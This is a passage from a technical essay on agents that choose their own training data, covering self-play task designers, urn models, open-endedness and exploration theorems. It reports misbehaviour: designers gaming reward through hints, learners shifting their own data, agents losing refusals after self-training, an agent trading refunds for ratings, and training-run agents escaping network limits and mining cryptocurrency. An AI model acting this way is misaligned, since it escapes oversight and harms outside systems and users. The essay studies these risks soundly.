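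The hint creates another loophole, because a designer can increase regret by moving useful information from the task description into the hint. Over the main run, the share of physics environments that displayed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the designer learned to set harder problems. That is plausible, but withholding the formula would also have raised the designer's reward if the hint supplied it. They could separate these explanations by checking how often the missing formula appears in the hint.

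These are still the strongest results for this kind of self-play among the systems described here. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of environments. Scores rose most on logic and other procedural puzzles and barely changed on competition mathematics. When the designer wrote tool-using environments instead, the same model gained 13.9 points on one test of multi-step tool use and 5.7 on another.

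Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and recorded the best score each version reached during training:

| Version | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.3 |
| No documents from outside | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The documents, 15,000 texts on mathematics and science, gave the designer new material for each round. A set of 100 environments contained the equivalent of about 68 distinct ones when the designer had the documents, compared with 4 when it did not. Without them, it once produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues cite similar findings by Ivison (2026), who also tried rewarding the proposer for variety and found that it learned to exploit that reward.

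Varied environments alone were not enough to improve the model. The version without designer training or memory still had its documents and produced equally varied environments, but its model ended up 9.7 points worse than before training. In Absolute Zero, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points. One possible reason is that Python computed every correct answer there, while a SPADE designer writes the scoring rules itself, so a badly written environment can reward the wrong behaviour. The experiment can't confirm this because it also removed the memory. Liu and colleagues detected the decline by testing the model on benchmarks it had not written. Its success in its own environments would not have been a reliable measure, because the model also controlled their difficulty and what counted as success.

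## Why the outcome is hard to predict

Even developers who know every rule of a system like SPADE may be unable to forecast its results, because the data for each update depend on the updates before it. In the notation used earlier,

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, data from D(θₖ)),

so the learning rule U changes the parameters θₖ using experience that those same parameters selected. Ordinary training also involves chance, but every run draws on the same D, so a lucky result in round 1 doesn't change which examples are available in round 2. When D depends on θ, it can. Two copies of a kitchen robot that differ by one lucky grip may practise on different drawers the next day, and then differ more the day after.

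### An urn with two tasks

Mathematicians have studied a minimal version of this loop, the Pólya urn, since the 1920s. An urn holds one ball for task A and one for task B. The agent draws a ball at random, practises that task, and puts the ball back along with another for the same task. Each round of practice therefore makes the same task more likely next time.

The agent draws A twice in a row with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It draws B twice with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every possible number of A's from 0 to n is equally likely. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, reports that the share of A always settles to some value, and that this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A run is as likely to end with A taking less than 10% of the practice as with A taking between 45% and 55%. Even someone who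 knows the rule perfectly needs a range as wide as 5% to 95% to be 90% sure of the long-run share.

The outcome is hard to forecast before the run starts but fairly easy once it is under way, because the early draws matter most. The first draw moves A's share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. If the first draw is A, there is a 75% chance that A will take up more than half of the practice in the long run. After 100 draws, the final share will be within ten percentage points of the share at that point at least about 95% of the time.

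A larger starting stock makes the final share easier to predict. With 50 balls for each task at the start, about 95% of runs end with a share between 40% and 60%. By analogy, an agent with a lot of earlier training might be less sensitive to its first few choices than one that starts with none.

### Which selection rules correct themselves

A small change to the rule removes the random outcome. In Friedman's urn, the agent adds α balls for the task it drew and β for the other one. Pemantle reports that if α > β > 0, the share always tends to one half. Suppose α is 3 and β is 1, and A currently makes up 90% of the balls. On average, A's share of the new balls is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4, or 70%, which pulls its overall share back towards one half.

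The theorem holds even if the agent adds 1,000 balls for the task it drew and only one for the other, but the pull toward balance is then extremely weak. With 3 and 1, the total number of draws must grow about fourfold to halve the average imbalance. With 1,000 and 1, it must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, which no real run could reach. A proof that a system eventually corrects itself is therefore of little use without an estimate of how long that takes.

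Bonuses based on visit counts correct themselves quickly, because practising a task makes it less attractive. An agent rewarded for learning progress also moves on once it has mastered a task, although it can neglect a task it has forgotten if progress is signed, meaning that getting worse counts as negative progress. Agent57's preference for high-scoring settings would by itself reinforce early luck, but its controller also discards old results and often picks settings at random.

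Rules that choose whatever resembles past choices or past successes are closer to Pólya's urn, and some are more extreme. For example, a robot that always practises on the drawer it has opened most often will never try another after its first success. Absolute Zero is a mixed case because its stored tasks serve as examples for new ones, which tends to reproduce whatever is common in the store, but the proposer is also instructed to produce something different. In SPADE, the outside documents seem to have acted like the β balls in Friedman's urn, bringing in new material regardless of what the designer had written before.

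### How self-generated data can steady learning

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the loop can also make learning more stable. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

In one experiment, an active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its own play. A passive agent with the same kind of network learns from the same data in the same order, but never chooses an action during training. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active one. Because the two had started from different random weights, they still preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average after 100 million steps.

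To remove the difference in starting weights, the researchers then trained one agent, copied it, froze the original and let the copy keep learning from the original's play. The copy started with a good policy and received data from that same policy, but its performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace the problem mainly to actions that are rare in the data. A network has to estimate the value of these actions, and its estimates are sometimes too high. An active agent that overestimates an action tries it, gets less reward than predicted and corrects the estimate. A passive agent never tries the action, so its estimate stays too high. When the passive agent generated 10–20% of its own data, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

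Taking away an agent's control over its experience can therefore make its behaviour less reliable. But the correction works only for errors that lead the agent to evidence against them. If an agent underestimates an action, it avoids that action and learns nothing more about it unless it explores, as with the kitchen robot whose faulty sensor makes a drawer look boring. Errors that don't affect the task reward aren't corrected. The experiments also used agents that estimate the value of each action in a game, so they don't show that a language model would collapse in the same way on fixed data.

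### Learners that change their own data

A learner that influences its own data can also improve its score by making the problem easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can learn to predict its readers better, or it can drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts are not always bad, since a collision warning system also changes its own data when drivers respond to its alerts and avoid crashing.

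In a very simple test of whether a learner exploits this opportunity, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, the noisy target and the lever. Both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the lever, the noisy target will be exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for the lever has an error of about 1.25 on the lever and none on the noisy target, so its total error is lower even though its lever prediction is worse.

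Ordinary gradient descent passes this test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, so it never connects a bad guess now with an easier target later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes the learning process by training several learners side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. If a learner happens to predict more than 0.5 for the lever, it looks better than the others and gets copied. Adding this method could produce high rates of failure, even though the error measure had not changed.

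Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. The agent had a discount factor of zero, so it should have ignored future rewards and defected every time. Some learning algorithms still led it to cooperate for higher rewards in later rounds.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations could change interests, so it shows the effect of this kind of selection when such changes are possible, not how common those conditions are. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

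These results make it risky to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward alone, because a change that engineers consider routine tuning can bring out a strategy that the reward already favoured. Developers who train several versions of an agent and keep the highest-scoring one apply a similar kind of selection by hand. An agent that chooses its own tasks is more concerning because it can affect how difficult its future data will be.

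### The argument from open-endedness

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that one class of systems is inherently unpredictable. They rely on a definition of open-endedness from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

In this definition, a system produces a sequence of artefacts, which might be programs, discoveries or successive versions of an agent. An observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error on artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

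- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If an observer stops watching at time t, then for any future artefact there will always be a later one that is harder for them to predict. Watching for longer improves their predictions of any given future artefact.

Sheth and colleagues conclude from the novelty condition that nobody can reliably foresee whether future artefacts will be safe. To express this, they add a function h that measures harm. The risk of an artefact A, judged with the knowledge Mₜ that the observer has at time t, is

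Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ].

The observer considers an artefact safe if its risk is no higher than a limit ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t*) > ε.

For example, suppose the risk limit is 0.05. In week 1, a tester estimates a risk of 0.01 for the program a system will write in week 2, and 0.2 for the program it will write in week 30. A certificate based on the week-2 program would not cover the week-30 program.

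Only part of this follows from the definition, which doesn't mention harm. A system that composed ever more surprising melodies could meet both conditions and never hurt anyone. Conversely, a controller whose fixed schedule turns the heating off in January satisfies the failure formula without producing anything novel. Sheth and colleagues also give a version of the formula for alignment, and acknowledge that it needs a measure of human values that novelty and learnability don't supply. Novelty and learnability don't supply a measure of harm either.

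The formula also describes a less troubling situation than the surrounding text does. It uses the tester's week-1 knowledge to assess both programs, so the tester can already see that the week-30 program is too risky. The dangerous case is when the estimate Rₜ(A at t*) is below the limit but the actual expected harm, E[h(A at t*)], is above it. Novelty makes this mistake more plausible, since people tend to misjudge what they can't predict, but doesn't make it certain.

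Novelty can also be very slight. If the observer's errors on successive artefacts are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, a larger error always lies ahead, but none reaches 1. Sheth and colleagues also infer that expected probability falls when expected error rises, which does not always follow. Suppose the observer gives one artefact a probability of 0.5, for a logarithmic error of 0.69, and gives a later artefact a probability of 0.99 in half of all runs and 0.03 in the other half. The average error rises to 1.76, but the average probability also rises, from 0.5 to 0.51.

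The learnability condition, however, means that continued observation improves the forecast. The condition sets no minimum improvement, so the forecast may remain poor. The definition therefore supports repeated testing, which Sheth and colleagues also recommend, over a single certificate. It doesn't support the claim that harm is impossible to anticipate.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a fixed reward gives people some basis for prediction, and that open-ended systems lack a fixed reward. But lacking a fixed reward is not part of the definition either. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which learned to win at Go. Its goal never changed, but expert players could not foresee the moves it would find.

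Whether the argument applies to an agent that only selects tasks depends on how many surprises the tasks can produce. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained on tasks from a space of 25 billion variants, where an automatic system prioritised the tasks that offered the most to learn. Its new abilities started to level off after about a month because the tasks and the size of its network were limited, so they call it open-ended only over that period. An agent with ten drawers or 25,000 fixed goals will also run out of surprises, and the argument that a bigger one always lies ahead will then no longer apply to it. An agent stuck in front of a noisy television isn't open-ended at all, because the observer either learns the distribution of the noise, which ends the novelty, or can't learn anything from past channels about the next.

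Sheth and colleagues reasonably say that weaker forms of the same risks can appear in partly adaptive systems, but this claim needs evidence from those systems. Pólya's urn also shows that unpredictability does not require open-endedness, because the long-run outcome can be impossible to predict in advance even when the agent only ever does A or B.

### Three levels of incentive

Even with a fixed set of tasks, developers need to predict what an agent will want to do with them. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which the answer can change:

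- The ideal objective is what the designers hope to achieve, including the avoidance of harm. In the kitchen, they want a robot that is useful around the house.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards, such as learning progress on drawers.
- The agent incentives are what the trained agent itself comes to pursue. The robot might end up seeking drawers that rattle, because rattling drawers often led to progress during training.

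In ordinary training, designers usually reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in open-ended search, the incentive is more like a hypothesis about which pressures will produce something useful. A learning-progress reward can encourage a robot to get better at opening drawers, for example, but nobody wants it to keep improving at that forever. A developer therefore has to predict both what the reward will produce and what the resulting agent will pursue when circumstances change.

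Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate both gaps with evolution, which they analyse as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, but humans pursue food and sex, among other things, and use birth control. They argue that this departure from the explicit incentive is partly good, because nearly everything of moral value in human life comes from people having gone beyond the goal of reproduction. An agent that faithfully pursued a crude explicit incentive might therefore be worse than one that did not.

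Small changes can have large effects in these systems, but many runs may share higher-level regularities that people could exploit. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, whereas cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem they were meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a system for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random seeds and measuring how far they diverge. In Pólya's urn, the standard deviation of A's final share would be about 29 percentage points across copies made at the start, and at most 5 points across copies made after 100 draws.

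Predictability also depends on what one tries to predict. The designers of the playground robot could reliably forecast that it would learn to bite the toy, but not the course its learning would take.

### Measured drift in language agents

Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People took two weeks to notice the change in its behaviour. Two groups of researchers have looked for such changes systematically by testing language agents before and after they learned from their own experience.

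In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, the case closest to self-directed selection. The models had 7 or 14 billion parameters, and all four gave fewer safe answers to standard collections of harmful requests than they had before self-training. When the researchers repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually, even though the self-written tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

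A short period of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising on tasks based on its recent failures, lost its ability to refuse some harmful instructions and to avoid phishing sites. Comparisons of each model with its own earlier version show that safety declined during self-training, but they can't separate the effect of self-chosen tasks from that of further training in general.

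An agent's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it used. With these strategies in its input, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. When told to treat the saved strategies as reference rather than rules, it refused 66.9%.

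In another experiment, a program guided only by performance spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps a model used to solve coding problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final arrangement, which looked harmless, the model wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

Saved experience might reduce safety merely by making the input longer, since a longer input can distract a model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Absolute Zero team) tested this explanation. Its agents collected experience from harmless web or household tasks and retrieved the three most relevant items at each step. As a control, the researchers replaced those items with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage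 of harmful requests that agents carried out in BrowserART, a test of web agents.

| Model | Before | With saved experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control stayed close to the starting level, so the content of the experience accounts for most of the increase. On household tasks, saved experience raised the figure by 3 to 9 points. GPT-4o became less safe when it retrieved more items, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

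Zhao and colleagues attribute the drift to what the agents recorded. Experience of harmless tasks provides examples of how to get things done but not of when to stop. In the individual cases they examined, most unsafe actions followed from such examples. In some cases, however, the experience mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. These made up 39% of Claude's cases on household tasks. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm.

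The researchers also added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing limited the rise in unsafe behaviour but made the agent less successful at harmless tasks, because it refused too often. The study shows how agents' own records affect them, but the researchers supplied all the tasks, so it didn't test what happens when agents choose what to practise.

This drift was fairly consistent in direction. In a version of the experiment with a fixed memory, all seven models became less safe on all three tests, although the increase in unsafe actions ranged from under 2 percentage points to 14. This supports Ecoffet and colleagues' suggestion that self-directed systems may be predictable in some ways. A developer who lets an agent learn from records of completed tasks has good reason to expect it to refuse less often.

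The timing can be much harder to forecast. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that saved its conversations and their ratings. They gave it ten test questions after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable through the first five tests, then became unsafe at the sixth. The logs show that between the fifth and sixth tests the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

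## Exploration that cannot be undone

Shao and colleagues could clear the memory of their simulated customer service agent and start again. Much novelty research relies on such resets. An Atari agent that jumps into a skull loses a life and soon gets another try, so a novelty bonus can send it back to the same skull thousands of times. A kitchen robot that drives off the top of the stairs may not get another try.

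An environment is ergodic if an agent that acts suitably can reach every state from every other state with probability 1. For example, a drawer that a robot can open and close forever is an ergodic environment. If the drawer can also break and the robot cannot repair it, the environment is not ergodic, however unlikely the break is.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that much of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, which contains no real danger because the agent can recover from every mistake. An algorithm designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically in others, because the assumption rules out catastrophes. Other simplifying assumptions are often harmless. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise may do only slightly worse with another.

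### How small risks add up

Suppose each trial of an unfamiliar action carries an independent 0.1% chance of an irreversible accident. The chance of at least one accident in n trials is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% after 100 trials, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. Running many copies at once reaches these totals sooner. If each step in each copy counted as a trial, the curious agent that learned from 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* would pass 5,000 trials on its third step.

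Agents usually explore less as they learn, but this may not be enough. Suppose the risk on trial t is 1/t, starting with trial 2. The chance of getting through trial n without an accident is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n,

which is 1% after 100 trials and keeps falling towards zero. An accident is therefore certain eventually. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the chance of surviving is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 50.5% after 100 trials and never falls below one half. The difference is that the risks 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on never exceed 0.65.

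An agent could limit its risk by exploring with probability 1/t² at step t, but it would then take fewer than two exploratory steps on average in its entire life. If it doesn't find the best reward in those few steps, it probably never will.

An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can also miss things, even though it explores infinitely often. Suppose an opportunity exists only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average it explores at only one of them. If a plan takes two exploratory steps in a row, the chance of trying it at step t is only about 1/t². An agent that must find the best behaviour in every possible environment has to explore more thoroughly, and Cohen and colleagues prove that doing so has a downside.

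### The guarantee and the theorem

The theorem concerns agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. Let Vₜ be the value of the agent's policy at step t, meaning the average reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. Let V*ₜ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent has the guarantee if

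V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 with probability 1

in every computable environment. These are all the worlds whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision, including worlds that change their rules or never return to an earlier state.

This guarantee compares the agent only with what is still possible. If the robot lies broken at the bottom of the stairs, V* and V are both zero, so its performance counts as optimal. A guarantee that the agent does as well as was possible from the beginning would be much stronger. Cohen and colleagues show that even the weaker guarantee causes problems.

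They prove that if an agent has the guarantee and the true environment satisfies an assumption described below, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The terms have exact meanings:

- An event is a set of complete, infinite histories of actions, observations and rewards, such as all the histories in which the robot breaks. It happens if the actual history belongs to that set.
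- An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with at least a fixed probability ε above zero. If no such situation and plan exist, the event becomes inaccessible.

The paper's title comes from applying this to the agent's own destruction. Either something destroys the agent, or at some point it permanently loses every recurring opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person a way to do so.

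The proof works for any event, whether the robot floods the kitchen or learns to make soup, so it doesn't depend on how one defines destruction.

The additional assumption, "No Heaven", is that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so for nearly all of the future that counts toward its value. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, one maximum reward followed by zero reward has a value of only 0.1.

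### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof shows that an agent with the guarantee cannot permanently give up on any plan. Suppose the robot drives down the stairs five times, survives, and never does it again, although it passes the stairs every day.

1. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot goes down the stairs a sixth time. After that, the robot receives the maximum reward forever.
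2. The robot never makes a sixth attempt, so everything it observes is equally likely in both worlds. It has no way to tell them apart, and it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second world, the best available value is 1 every time the robot stands at the top of the stairs. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap between them never closes.
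4. The second world is computable, because a program could simulate the real world and count to six. The guarantee therefore covers it, and the robot has broken the guarantee.

The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of attempts, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to plans of any length. The robot must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has at least probability ε of destroying the robot each time, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

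The third step requires the No Heaven assumption. If the robot already received nearly maximum reward all the time, the imaginary reward on the stairs would offer almost no improvement, and the robot could stop exploring without breaking the guarantee.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent with the guarantee has to try jumping even if it also thinks it is unlikely to fly.

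Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall over its lifetime go to zero. Such an agent can ignore opportunities that become ever rarer, but the event still has to happen if the opportunities take up a lasting share of its time.

### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, the first agent proved to have the strong guarantee. A year later, the same researchers proved that the guarantee was dangerous.

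Inq starts with a probability for every computable environment, favouring those that a short program can describe, and updates these probabilities as it learns. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. When it explores, it follows an "expedition", the plan of m steps that it expects to teach it the most. It measures what it has learned by the information gain,

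Σ w′(ν) log( w′(ν)/w(ν) ),

where w(ν) is the probability it gave environment ν before the expedition and w′(ν) is the probability afterwards. If it began with two equally likely accounts of what lies behind a door, and opening the door settles the matter, the gain is one bit.

At each step, the chance that Inq takes the next action of a particular expedition is

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

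where η is a constant. The cap means that expeditions of one step can take up at most half of its actions, and expeditions of two steps at most a sixth. Inq also decides afresh at every step whether to continue. At the cap, the chance of each step in a three-step expedition is 1/36, so Inq completes about one in 47,000.

Information gain avoids the noisy television problem, because once Inq is sure that a coin is fair, another flip teaches it nothing. But the formula has no term for reward or harm, so Inq may still go down the stairs if it expects to learn enough there, even if it also expects to lose reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn, which means its probability of exploring goes to zero over time. It still explores thoroughly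 enough for the theorem to apply. Cohen and colleagues report that Inq and the other known agents with either guarantee try everything even when No Heaven is false.

### Agents outside the theorem

No computer program can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so no working system has the full guarantee. Inq isn't computable, and the researchers tested an approximation of it in small grid worlds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Agent57 or a language model in self-play will destroy anything.

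The theorem also doesn't give the time by which an accident is likely. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and each exploratory step has a 10% chance of destroying it. Its chance of survival falls to one half after roughly 500 steps. If the chance of destruction is 1% instead, this takes roughly 10³⁰ steps, far longer than any machine will run. An accident is certain in the long run in both cases, but only the first would concern an engineer. The estimate of 99.3% over 5,000 trials is more useful for a real robot, and it can be calculated without the theorem by assuming a fixed risk and independent trials.

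A sandbox or a limit on the agent's actions can also satisfy the theorem harmlessly. If a locked gate keeps the robot away from the stairs, falling down them is inaccessible from the start. Calling that robot incapacitated would be odd, since it can still do everything its owner wants. But this works only if the event really is inaccessible, and developers can be wrong about that.

Agents with more modest aims can stop exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, excludes none of them in advance, yet it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues' own discussion of AIXI shows this, so their statement that their results apply to any agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance is too broad.

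They demonstrate this with a simpler agent of the same kind. It can press button 0, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or button 1, which gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to button 1 never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying button 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries button 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button will never give a reward rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. If the button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out. An agent with the strong guarantee has to avoid that loss in every possible world, so it must keep taking risks.

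### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a mentor (a person or an existing system that people trust) choose the next action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Mentee's rule for when to defer resembles Inq's. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and mentor policies, then estimates how much these probabilities would change if the mentor acted for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.

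Two results follow if Mentee's discounting doesn't make it ever more far-sighted, and if it initially assigns some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. First, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn. Second, Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, because by then it can accurately predict the results of both policies and would notice if its own were worse. Mentee may also do better than the mentor, who doesn't need to be an expert.

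Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that neither result guarantees safety. Mentee can still destroy something while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The guarantee about its value also has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. It can therefore still hold after Mentee has broken the robot, since the mentor couldn't do any better with a broken one.

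Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of Mentee, Inq and two other agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 at every step from then on. An agent that enters ten unknown squares therefore has an 89% chance of hitting a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

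Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the other three agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, and deferred to it on only 6.7% of steps. This shows a small amount of help can be enough, but the comparison favoured Mentee because its mentor had a perfect map of the traps and the other agents had no help. The experiment didn't test what happens when a mentor makes mistakes.

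In practice, much depends on finding a mentor who won't cause the harm in question. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They think that if the mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they come up, it is better to let the agent explore and have the mentor block those actions. They chose deferral because a person may avoid a complicated and dangerous series of actions only because they never think of it, and may fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

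They compare this to raising children. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

### Incidents during training

Agents in training have recently affected systems outside the environment their developers intended. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a language-model agent called ROME, describes one case. During training, the agent tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, then linked the violations to the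 agent because they recurred across several runs and coincided with when it was using tools and running code.

OpenAI disclosed another case in September 2026. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after the company strengthened its defences and blocked internet access. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' activity since an incident in July, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, whether or not they were in training.

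Novelty seeking is not known to have caused any of this. *Let It Flow* attributes ROME's behaviour to side effects of using tools under reinforcement learning, and its account of the incident doesn't mention a novelty bonus. That explanation is incomplete, since mining cryptocurrency has no obvious use in completing the assigned tasks. The news reports on OpenAI don't identify novelty seeking as a cause either. An agent that tries many actions to earn a task reward could also find a way out without any reward for novelty. Researchers could test whether a novelty bonus makes such behaviour more likely by training otherwise identical agents with and without one, inside a closed imitation of the outside network, and counting their attempts to leave.

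The incidents are relevant to the theorem for a different reason. Each agent found a way past the limits its developer had set on what it could reach, so events the developers had treated as inaccessible were accessible. Deleting the agent would not undo what it had already done to someone else's system.

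## Why later correction may fail

Developers who dislike what an agent has learned can delete the agent, restore an earlier copy or train it further. Only further training is meant to keep the useful things the agent has learned since the earlier copy was made, and it changes the agent only through the experience it provides. If the agent chooses that experience, its choices also affect whether the correction works.

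### Waiting for the right examples

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to pick up knives by the blade. Its developers change the task reward so that it rewards only picking them up by the handle, and the robot needs 500 episodes with knives to learn the new grip. If it chooses knives in 1% of its episodes, the correction takes 50,000 episodes on average. If it chooses them in 0.1%, the correction takes 500,000. At one episode a minute, day and night, that is about 35 days in the first case and nearly a year in the second.

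A novelty bonus can easily produce shares this small. Suppose the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a situation. An agent that always goes where the bonus is highest spreads its visits evenly, so it spends 1% of its episodes on knives if there are 100 situations and 0.1% if there are 1,000. If the robot keeps discovering new situations, the share keeps falling. Changing the task reward doesn't make knives novel again, because the bonus depends only on the number of visits. After 400 visits, the bonus for the knife drawer is 0.05, whichever end of the knife the developers want the robot to hold. The robot might need 20 visits to learn to predict what a knife will do, but 500 to change its grip.

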